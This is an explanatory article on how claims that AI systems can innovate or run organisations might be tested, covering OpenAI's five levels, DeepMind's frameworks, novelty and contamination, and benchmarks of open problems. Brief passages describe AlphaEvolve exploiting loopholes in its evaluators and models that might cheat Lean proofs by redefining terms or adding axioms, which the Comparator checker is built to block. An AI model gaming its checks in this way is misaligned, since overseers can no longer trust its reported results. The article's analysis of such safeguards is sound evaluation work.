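# Can AI systems produce original innovations or run whole organisations? How the claims are tested

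## What do AI companies mean by "innovators" and "organisations"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build one. Nobody agrees on exactly what would count as AGI, so some companies and researchers have divided the path to it into stages to describe progress. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, lists five. The last two are AI that innovates and AI that does the work of a whole organisation. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive made a prediction that sounds much like a claim to the first of these two stages.

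Arguments about these claims often use a few technical terms. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a bank account. It can buy a plane ticket, for example, while a chatbot only lists the flights. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets people compare models. The choice of harness can change a benchmark score a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, in the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% in another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate.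 A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

### The five levels and their wordings

OpenAI showed its levels to staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg broke the story on 11 July, as Fortune (2024) noted the next day. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the list. According to Bloomberg's report, in the version that ran as NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*, OpenAI regarded it as a work in progress and might alter it after hearing from employees, investors and the board. The levels are:

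1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators (the Innovator level), on which the reports differ.
5. Organisations (the Organisation level), meaning AI that can "do the work of an organization".

Press reports describe the Innovator level either as AI that helps with invention or as AI that invents. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, including AI that can "aid in invention". Quartz similarly says the innovator helps to develop inventions. Bloomberg's own reporters, in the text that NDTV carried, wrote of AI that can "come up with new innovations", and The Decoder also says the innovator makes inventions. Two months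 later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went through the levels at a T-Mobile investor event, and McKay, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, described the fourth as AI "capable of new scientific discoveries".

The choice of wording affects which systems qualify. Suppose a chemist decides to look for a better battery electrolyte and has an idea for one. An AI assistant then searches the literature, writes the simulation code and tidies up the patent application. The assistant has aided in an invention, so it reaches the Innovator level on the first wording, but it is hard to see how that wording would exclude a search engine or a spreadsheet. It falls short on the second wording because it has not come up with anything. The second, stronger wording fits a case that OpenAI announced in May 2026. The company said that one of its internal models had autonomously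 disproved a 1946 conjecture in geometry, and mathematicians then verified and refined the result. Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'* reports that Altman cited it as an example of AGI accelerating research.

The Organisation level has only one wording, but it can be read in two ways. An organisation's work may mean only the tasks that its staff carry out. In an accountancy firm, for example, AI could prepare the returns, send the invoices and answer the phone while a human owner still chose the clients, set the fees and decided when to open a second office. On the second reading, the work includes those decisions too, so the level requires organisational autonomy, which is the ability of AI agents to set an organisation's direction, coordinate its work and keep it going without human direction. The summary that NDTV ran above Bloomberg's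 report fits the second reading better, because it describes the fifth level as a system "akin to an autonomous organization".

Altman's more recent remarks lean towards the first reading. He told Axios (2026) that with Astra a person can start and run a small business, and that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", a line also quoted in The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*. In this picture, a human founder is still in charge. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked how far OpenAI was from internally using an arrangement in which colleagues' agents settle most matters between themselves and escalate the rest. That would be only a modest step towards the stronger reading, but Altman answered, "Very far." He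 suspected that the reason was lack of effort and not any shortcoming of the models, though if nobody has made the effort, that suspicion is untested.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

Google's AI laboratory had published a different scheme eight months before OpenAI's became public. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on both performance and generality. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of these adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Emerging", the level below "Competent", covers systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The scheme also classes each system as either narrow, if it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, if it handles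 a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate six-step scale: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, with "agent" meaning fully autonomous. Greater capability makes the higher steps possible, but people may choose a lower one for safety or because they want to learn to do the task themselves. Axios remarked in 2024 that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google's mention AI that acts on its own initiative. That is a fair description of OpenAI's list and Google's performance levels, but it overlooks the autonomy scale. Separating autonomy from capability also helps distinguish the two readings of the Organisation level, since a firm could have AI good enough to direct the whole business and still use it only as a consultant.

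A system that designed new antibiotics better than any chemist alive but could do nothing else would reach the Innovator level on OpenAI's list under either wording, since neither specifies a number of fields. Morris and colleagues would class it as "Superhuman Narrow AI" rather than any grade of AGI. The same category includes AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence more accurately than the world's top scientists.

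Morris and colleagues base a general language model's overall rating on the minimum level it reaches across most tasks, so excelling in one field, such as number theory, does not raise it. For example, they rated ChatGPT in September 2023 as "Competent" at short essays and simple coding, but "Emerging" overall.

Two options for generality are arguably too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for treating generality as a yes-or-no property. A system that invents across chemistry and materials science but is useless at law fits neither "narrow" nor "general" well, but it would have a place on a graded scale.

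DeepMind's newer framework replaces the ladder with a profile of separate abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning, problem solving, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They propose testing each faculty with tasks that developers have not seen and that an independent party has checked. A sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The profile would show, for each faculty, the share of these adults that the system outperforms.

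The antibiotic designer would do badly on such a profile, presumably scoring very low on social cognition, and its inventions would not appear in it. Burnell and colleagues choose not to score creativity separately. They point out that the common definition requires an output to be both novel and of high quality, and that quality is subjective and varies by field, especially when the output has features nobody has seen before. They would test some of the ingredients of creativity, such as flexible thinking and knowledge of the world.

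The human sample limits what such a profile can prove. A system that outscores 99% of secondary-school graduates at reasoning matches the top 1%, and most of those people never invent anything. The profile might explain why a system fails to innovate, but it could hardly show that a system does innovate. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system for a given purpose must also test it end to end on that work. Their framework is still a plan. The profiles they print are of hypothetical systems, and they consider existing benchmarks inadequate for the job.

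They also recommend testing the whole system, including the harness. They acknowledge the odd result that the same model then counts as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

### Is it a scale at all?

A more basic doubt about OpenAI's list is that its five levels may describe separate uses of AI rather than steps on a scale. Anything that reaches a higher point on a scale has passed the lower ones, but human abilities don't work that way. Many people manage errands and projects for others without being able to solve problems at doctoral level, so a capable agent (level 3) need not be a reasoner (level 2) in OpenAI's sense. Many organisations run grocery shops, taxi fleets and factories without employing anyone with a PhD. An AI system might do an organisation's work without ever innovating, or it might invent things but be unable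 to work alone for three days. AlphaFold already skips a step, since it aids invention but cannot hold a conversation, which is level 1.

One answer is that the numbers reflect difficulty. The presenter of a 2024 video commentary, *OpenAI: "We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning"*, read the list as five things people do, each harder than the one before. This reading does not resolve the problem of the taxi fleet.

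Altman's own remarks suggest a better answer, which is to read the list as a forecast of the order in which one family of systems acquires its abilities. McKay reports that at the T-Mobile event Altman described level 2 as a springboard to level 3. An agent that works for days will run into errors that no one foresaw and have to reason its way out of them, so a company that builds one general-purpose model after another will probably get reasoners first and useful agents soon after. AlphaFold belongs to another family, so it is not a counterexample to this forecast.

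The answer is convincing for levels 2 and 3, and perhaps for level 4, since research takes long stretches of unsupervised work. It is weak for level 5, because Altman's springboard argument is about agents and doesn't explain why invention should come before running an organisation. Even if the forecast turned out right, an AI system that kept a shop in profit would not have shown whether it could invent, so the two levels need separate tests.

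### What would make a level testable

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes five criteria that a definition of AGI must meet before independent judges can settle whether a system satisfies it. The paper grades definitions low, partial or high on each criterion, with no total score. OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", gets "partial" on all five. Aguilera Briones chose and graded the definitions alone, and no second grader has checked the results, so the grades deserve less weight than the criteria. The criteria are listed below as questions, with any answers found in OpenAI's descriptions of its top two levels.

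| Criterion | Question | Innovator level | Organisation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Could competent judges agree on a pass or a fail? | No pass mark for "aid" or "innovations" | No list of the work, no pass mark |
| Generality | Does the definition fix the required breadth in advance? | No number of fields | A kiosk or a hospital would do |
| Autonomy | Must the system set its own goals, and how far? | Unstated | Unstated; the two readings differ |
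| Comparison | Better than whom, or than what standard? | None | "An organization" of unknown size and quality |
| Stability | Will the same rule mean the same thing later? | OpenAI may revise it | OpenAI may revise it |

Aguilera Briones accepts a definition that counts prompted work or one that demands independent goals, as long as it says which. A simple, testable definition of the Innovator level might require a system to work in three fields fixed beforehand, with no human hints after the first instruction. Outside specialists would have to judge its results new and correct as often as those of a typical postdoctoral researcher. People would argue about the choice of fields and the comparison with a postdoc, but the definition would still set a standard that a system could fail to meet.

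Some proposals set numerical thresholds. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a system reaches the level "Self-Improving AI" only if, among other conditions, the capability it gains per unit of resources stays above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. For a higher level, the minimum rate of gain must be made public before the audit period begins, so that no one can change it after seeing the results.

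A test can be this precise and still have low construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. The result would be easy to verify, but an AI could pass without any organisational ability by making one lucky bet on a volatile asset. Morris and colleagues also worry that a test which rewards only profit could introduce risks of its own.

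Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the definition. He notes that an author who stands to gain may still be right. OpenAI wrote the levels, planned to show them to investors, kept the power to revise them and announced its own position on them.

### Which level has OpenAI claimed?

At the July 2024 meeting, OpenAI's executives said the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. That October, at OpenAI's developer conference, Altman said the company had "clearly got to level two" with o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. He expected level 3 in the "not distant future". These quotations come from a machine transcript in the 2024 video commentary. Altman also lists the five levels there and adds "like, roughly".

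The big announcements of 2026 did not mention level numbers. When Astra appeared in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (*OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, Formosa Deportiva). OpenAI's stated aims for the coming years, as summarised by TechRadar, are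 an automated AI researcher, a faster economy and a personal AGI for everyone. These overlap with levels 4 and 5, but OpenAI did not tie them to either.

Altman came closest to claiming the Innovator level at a preview of Astra for important customers. Axios (2026) reports that he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". This is the stronger of the two wordings because it makes the system itself the inventor. He was making a prediction about a product that OpenAI was about to sell, and he did not say who would decide which inventions matter.

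## What counts as an original innovation?

Altman's prediction that Astra would invent new things "in a way that matters" sets two conditions, novelty and value. Psychologists use much the same two. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger wrote in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012) that creativity "requires both originality and effectiveness". This rules out both a page of random letters, which is useless, and a photocopied recipe, which isn't original. Innovation also requires that the result reach people who can use it. The *Oslo Manual* (2018), a guide for statistical offices that count innovations, includes a new product only once a firm has made it available to users, and a new process only once the firm is running it.

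Years can pass before a new invention proves valuable. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at the American company 3M, tried to make a very strong glue and instead got a weak one that stuck to paper and peeled off cleanly. It was new, but for years nobody at 3M knew what to do with it. In 1974 his colleague Art Fry wanted bookmarks that would stay put in his hymn book, and in 1980 the company began selling Post-it Notes across the United States. Experts judging the glue in 1970 would probably have rated it high for novelty and low for value. The same could happen to a molecule that an AI system designs today. Specialists can check fairly quickly whether anyone has made it before, but its value may take a decade to show.

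### New to whom?

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she called P-creative (for "psychological"), from ideas that nobody has had before, which she called H-creative (for "historical"). If a child works out unaided that two odd numbers always add up to an even one, her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because people have known this for thousands of years. You could check whether she had been taught it by asking her teacher what the class has covered. It is harder to check whether an idea is new to a language model, because its training text may include a large part of the public internet, and outsiders rarely get to search it.

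Boden also distinguished three ways to reach a new idea. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds something that the rules of a field already allow but nobody has reached, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new geometries. The geometry result that OpenAI announced in May 2026 looks mostly combinational. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to this problem. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the result a real conceptual advance with some small new abstractions, but one that draws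 together ideas already in the literature. His comments appear in Zhang (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style breakthrough?"), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a feature in *Nature*.

Patent law gives examiners a procedure for judging novelty. Under the European Patent Convention, an invention is new if it does not belong to the "state of the art", meaning everything available to the public in any form before the date of the application. The examiner looks for a single earlier source that discloses every feature of the invention. If every source lacks at least one feature, the invention is new.

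Novelty alone is easy to achieve, and an umbrella with a bottle opener screwed to its handle could well qualify. The invention must therefore also involve an inventive step, which American law calls non-obviousness. This is judged from the viewpoint of an imaginary "person skilled in the art", who knows everything public in the field but has only ordinary ingenuity. At the European Patent Office, the examiner usually picks the closest earlier invention, works out what technical problem the differences solve, and asks whether the skilled person would have solved it the same way. For this test, the examiner may combine several sources. American courts also consider whether others sought the solution for years without success, which suggests that it was probably not obvious.

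A test of AI could borrow the fixed date, the search of the record and the comparison with an ordinary practitioner from patent law. It would still need its own measure of value, because a patentable invention has to work and have some practical application, but it doesn't have to be something people want. European patent law also excludes scientific theories and mathematical methods as such, so the theory of relativity could not be patented under it.

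### What an innovator has to be able to do

Silver's glue required at least five abilities, and an AI innovator would need them too:

- **Choosing a problem.** Someone has to decide that a stronger glue is worth months of work.
- **Generating candidates.** A chemist thinks of mixtures that might do the job.
- **Judging which are promising.** There are far more possible mixtures than anyone has time to make.
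- **Testing them.** The chemist makes the glue and measures how well it sticks.
- **Recognising an unexpected result.** The weak glue failed at its purpose, and Silver kept it anyway.

A system doesn't have to choose a problem when the examiner supplies one. An examiner who asks for a proof of a given conjecture has already decided that the conjecture is worth proving and has stated it precisely. In a closed-answer problem, where the examiner already knows the answer, the system can also infer that an answer exists, which may help it a good deal. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties who set AI models to work on unsolved problems, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that they learned to word their prompts so that the problem seemed easier than it was.

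A supplied problem can make other abilities unnecessary too. If the examiner provides a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed solution, the system doesn't have to devise its own tests. A test that scores glue by its strength would give Silver's weak glue close to zero, so nobody could earn credit on it for noticing that a failure is interesting.

In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) grades tasks by how much they leave the system to work out for itself. At the low end, the examiner names the problem and specifies what a solution should include. In the middle, the examiner names a type of problem. At the high end, the examiner names only a field, and the system has to find problems there and solve them, which is roughly what the head of a research group does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks that solving a conjecture isn't enough and that AI must come up with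 groundbreaking conjectures of its own, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compares the ideal system to "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed". He wants tests of whether a model can challenge what it learned in training and ask questions that are not obvious.

Few tests score these abilities separately, but *EurekaBench* (2026) partly does. Its 26 long tasks come from six fields, including neuroscience and plasma physics. In one, different models of how heat and particles move predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. An agent has to run experiments and propose a mechanism. The benchmark then scores whether the mechanism respects known scientific constraints, how accurately it predicts, and how many of 306 expert-verified insights can be derived across the tasks. The agents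 beat the human scientists on prediction but fell well short of them on insight.

### Why novelty is hard to establish

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made a public mistake about novelty. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts 1,217 problems there, of which 652 remain unsolved.

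eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that the mathematician Mark Sellke first made a fairly careful statement: GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, all open for decades. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. The Decoder explains that "open" on the website only means that Bloom himself doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions.

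In the Bloomberg opinion column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That seems harsh on the model. Sellke's wording was accurate, and Weil introduced the error by reading "listed as open" as "unsolved". Finding a forgotten proof is also good research assistance, though it isn't invention because the proof already existed.

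People who were trying to avoid the same mistake soon made it. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that this was the second time he had made this mistake. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site had marked as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four and found old solutions to nine others, so more than two thirds of those 13 had already been solved.

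One earlier paper is enough to disprove a claim of novelty, but no search can prove one, because the idea might be in a paper the search missed, perhaps in another language or in another field's vocabulary. Novelty is even harder to establish for language models because of contamination, which means that a test's answers are in a model's training data or in sources it can look up. When GPT-5 looked up the Erdős solutions, it gave references that Bloom could check, but a model that reproduces an idea from its training data may reword it and give no reference.

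Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how often this happens. They recruited 13 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and gave them 50 research documents written by AI. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics in the experts' specialities, generated with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other fourteen had been showcased in earlier work: four proposals from a study in which experts had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source, whereas reviewers normally assume that a submission is honest.

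The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to a part of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier works. These top two scores roughly match the patent examiner's two searches, for a single source and for an obvious combination. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5 with the source authors' confirmation. The total was 18 (36%) when cases where the source authors could not be reached were included. Five of the fourteen showpieces were among the confirmed cases.

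One of these showcased examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had called the same thing a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the method matched step by step. The earlier paper's authors agreed that it was plagiarism, which the expert reviewers in the original study had missed.

Software did worse than the experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested several ways of detecting the copying. When shown a proposal and its source side by side, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source themselves with an academic search engine, GPT-4o's rate fell to 68.5% and Claude's to 51.3%. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the research tool OpenScholar, which Gupta and Pruthi tried on 36 of the proposals,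 caught none. The main difficulty is therefore finding the right paper, as it was with the Erdős problems.

The 24% is hard to interpret because Gupta and Pruthi did not check human proposals for plagiarism in the same way, and researchers reinvent or borrow methods too. Experts told to look for plagiarism may also see it where there is none. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered an expert's score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. The study covers one field and models from 2024, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current systems. Its more lasting finding is that expert reviewers can rate an idea as new because nobody has asked them to look for the original.

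### Training a model on the past

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Hassabis proposed training a language model only on text written by 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The model could not copy the theory because it would never have seen it. In Boden's terms, this tests for P-creativity, since the theory would be new to the model even though people have known it for a century.

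Data scientists use a similar method called out-of-time testing, in which they fit a forecasting model to data from before a chosen date and score it on later data. Hawkins suggests using the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin to test AI research ability this way. The paper drew on the work of many researchers and needed no laboratory. He would restrict every stage of training to text from before the paper, including the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

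*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues reword landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. This makes the answer harder to recognise, but it is still in the model's training data. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text, though this costs much more than prompting a current model.

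Keeping modern information out of old training text is difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) that was trained on English text published before 1931. Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The best software for transcribing scanned pages is an AI model that sometimes inserts modern facts. Despite filtering, talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Fine-tuning also introduced modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used a 2026 model to judge talkie's answers and another to converse with it.

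One way to check a cutoff is to compare how well the model predicts text from before and after it. The usual unit is bits per byte, and a higher figure means worse prediction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports 1.24 bits per byte for text from before its model's cutoff and 1.60 for text from after it. One would expect this increase if the later text was unfamiliar, but later text might also be harder for any model to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, therefore recommends comparing the increase with that of a control model. Even then, the figure is an average over a great deal of text, so a single footnote on general relativity in the training data could ruin Hassabis's test while barely changing the figure.

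The most direct attempt so far comes from Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model on text from before 1900 in the hope that it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. Zhang reports that Hla described to it physical effects already observable at the time, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. On the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers failed and merely imitated the style of old physics books.

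The remark about pulses stands out only to a reader who knows how physics later developed. If researchers collect thousands of answers and pick the one that resembles modern physics, they are doing the judging themselves, with a century of hindsight. The lift was also a large hint, because thinking of it was part of Einstein's achievement. A fairer test would make the model commit to one theory before anyone saw its answers, and ask it for a numerical prediction. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory gives about twice that. If a model with a 1911 training cutoff derived the larger figure, the result would be hard to dismiss unless later material had leaked into its training data.

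Success of that kind would be strong evidence that a model can generate a transformational idea and work out its consequences. It would not show that the model can choose a problem, since Hassabis chose this one, knowing that it has an answer. The date he chose also makes the task easier, because special relativity, the lift argument and the mathematics of curved space were all in print by 1911.

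Failure would show much less. Hla's model has only about 3.3 billion parameters, and old text is scarce and full of transcription errors. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If that model failed, the cause might be its size rather than a general limit of AI. To find out which, researchers could train a model of the same size on modern text and test whether it can make a discovery from after its cutoff. Failing to find general relativity also would not show that a model cannot innovate, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, and some of them were excellent innovators.

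Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that larger models will fail too. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues by elimination. Induction, which infers a rule from many observations, could not have produced general relativity because there were too few. Deduction could not have produced it either, because it starts from axioms, and the necessary axioms were missing. He concludes that Einstein must have used abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and holds that language models have no mechanism for it. His argument about Einstein is more convincing than his claim about language models. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the supposed limit debatable, since Google's Co-Scientist system has produced hypotheses, and laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from them. That is weak evidence against Zahavy, because proposing a hypothesis within biology is a smaller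 step than replacing the axioms of physics, and it is unclear how much of the judging people did.

Testing AI systems in invented worlds could avoid both leakage and the shortage of old text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving them artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can find simple theories there. If they could, but still produced nothing comparable about the real world, part of the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test. In a similar experiment, Mullainathan and his colleagues showed a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

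Wolf suggests using a discovery made after a current model's training data ends instead. The test could then use a full-size model with modern training, and nobody would have to clean a century of text. It would work only for a short time, because the next model's training data will probably include the discovery, and results often circulate in talks and drafts before they are published. The examiner would also still know the answer and could give it away in the wording of the question.

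## Can AI solve problems that no one has solved?

An open problem has no known answer when the test begins, so the examiner can't leak one, and a model that solves the problem has normally done more than recall an answer. The exception is a problem whose solution was published and then forgotten, like the ones behind OpenAI's mistaken announcement of October 2025.

Answers to unsolved problems are hard to mark because there is no answer key, and expert judges are slow and may disagree. Some solutions, though, are hard to find but easy to check. Seating 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table could take days, but anyone with a list of the enemies can check the finished plan in minutes. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a "generator–verifier gap" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. An unsolved problem with a good verifier is the cleanest test of originality, because the model has no answer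 to copy and a pass doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

### Searching with a scoring program

Google DeepMind built a system called AlphaEvolve around such checks. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described it in 2025. It works in a loop:

1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs the first and scores the result.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
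3. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The database keeps the best programs, and also some that are merely different, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. The loop then goes back to step 2.

The method can work even if most of the language model's suggestions are wrong, because the evaluator discards the bad ones. Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, in 2023. It used much the same loop to improve a single short function, and found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve can rewrite much longer programs than FunSearch could, and needs thousands of suggestions from the model rather than millions.

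AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers multiply them constantly, for example to draw graphics or run AI models. The textbook way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The saving grows with larger matrices, because you can cut a huge matrix into blocks and use the method on the blocks, then on the blocks within them. AlphaEvolve found the method indirectly, by improving a search program that then found it. The evaluator scored the program by the fewest multiplications it could reach. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the algebra.

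People soon improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results. Its 48-step method needed complex numbers even when the matrices contained only ordinary ones. About a month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-step method without them. In a problem about the sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a record from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Robert Gerbicz then raised it to 1.1730 with his own construction. AlphaEvolve may therefore set a new record because few people had worked hard on the problem, rather than because people couldn't have beaten the old one.

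In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and beat it on several. The researchers had to write their evaluators very carefully because AlphaEvolve was good at finding loopholes. If an evaluator tolerated small rounding errors, the search could drift towards solutions that passed only because of those errors.

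### Proofs that a computer can check

AlphaEvolve can work only on problems where a program can score the answer. Most open problems in mathematics require a proof that something is true in every case, and a proof has no score. Two earlier benchmarks of open problems, HorizonMath and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, mostly avoid this difficulty by requiring a checkable object, such as a particular graph or formula. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this approach has drawbacks. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, and in July 2026 it removed two because their verifiers could not reliably identify correct answers.

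A proof assistant avoids most of these problems. Lean, the one most widely used in this work, is a programming language in which a mathematician writes a theorem as a line of code and its proof as a program. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is true as written, barring a bug in the kernel.

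Lean only checks a proof against the statement as written. The Goldbach conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translated it into Lean and forgot the words "above 2", a model could disprove that statement with the number 2. Lean would accept the disproof, but the real conjecture would remain open. A person who knows the subject still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

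A model might also cheat by redefining "prime" so that a conjecture becomes trivially true, or by adding the conjecture as an axiom. Epoch AI therefore uses Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator rejects any proof that changes the statement or a definition behind it, or that adds an axiom. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again in a separate environment that the model can't access.

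### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Epoch AI used this method for FrontierMath Erdős, which it released in September 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from those still open on his website of Erdős problems. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and included a conjecture only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He admits the choice is personal, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

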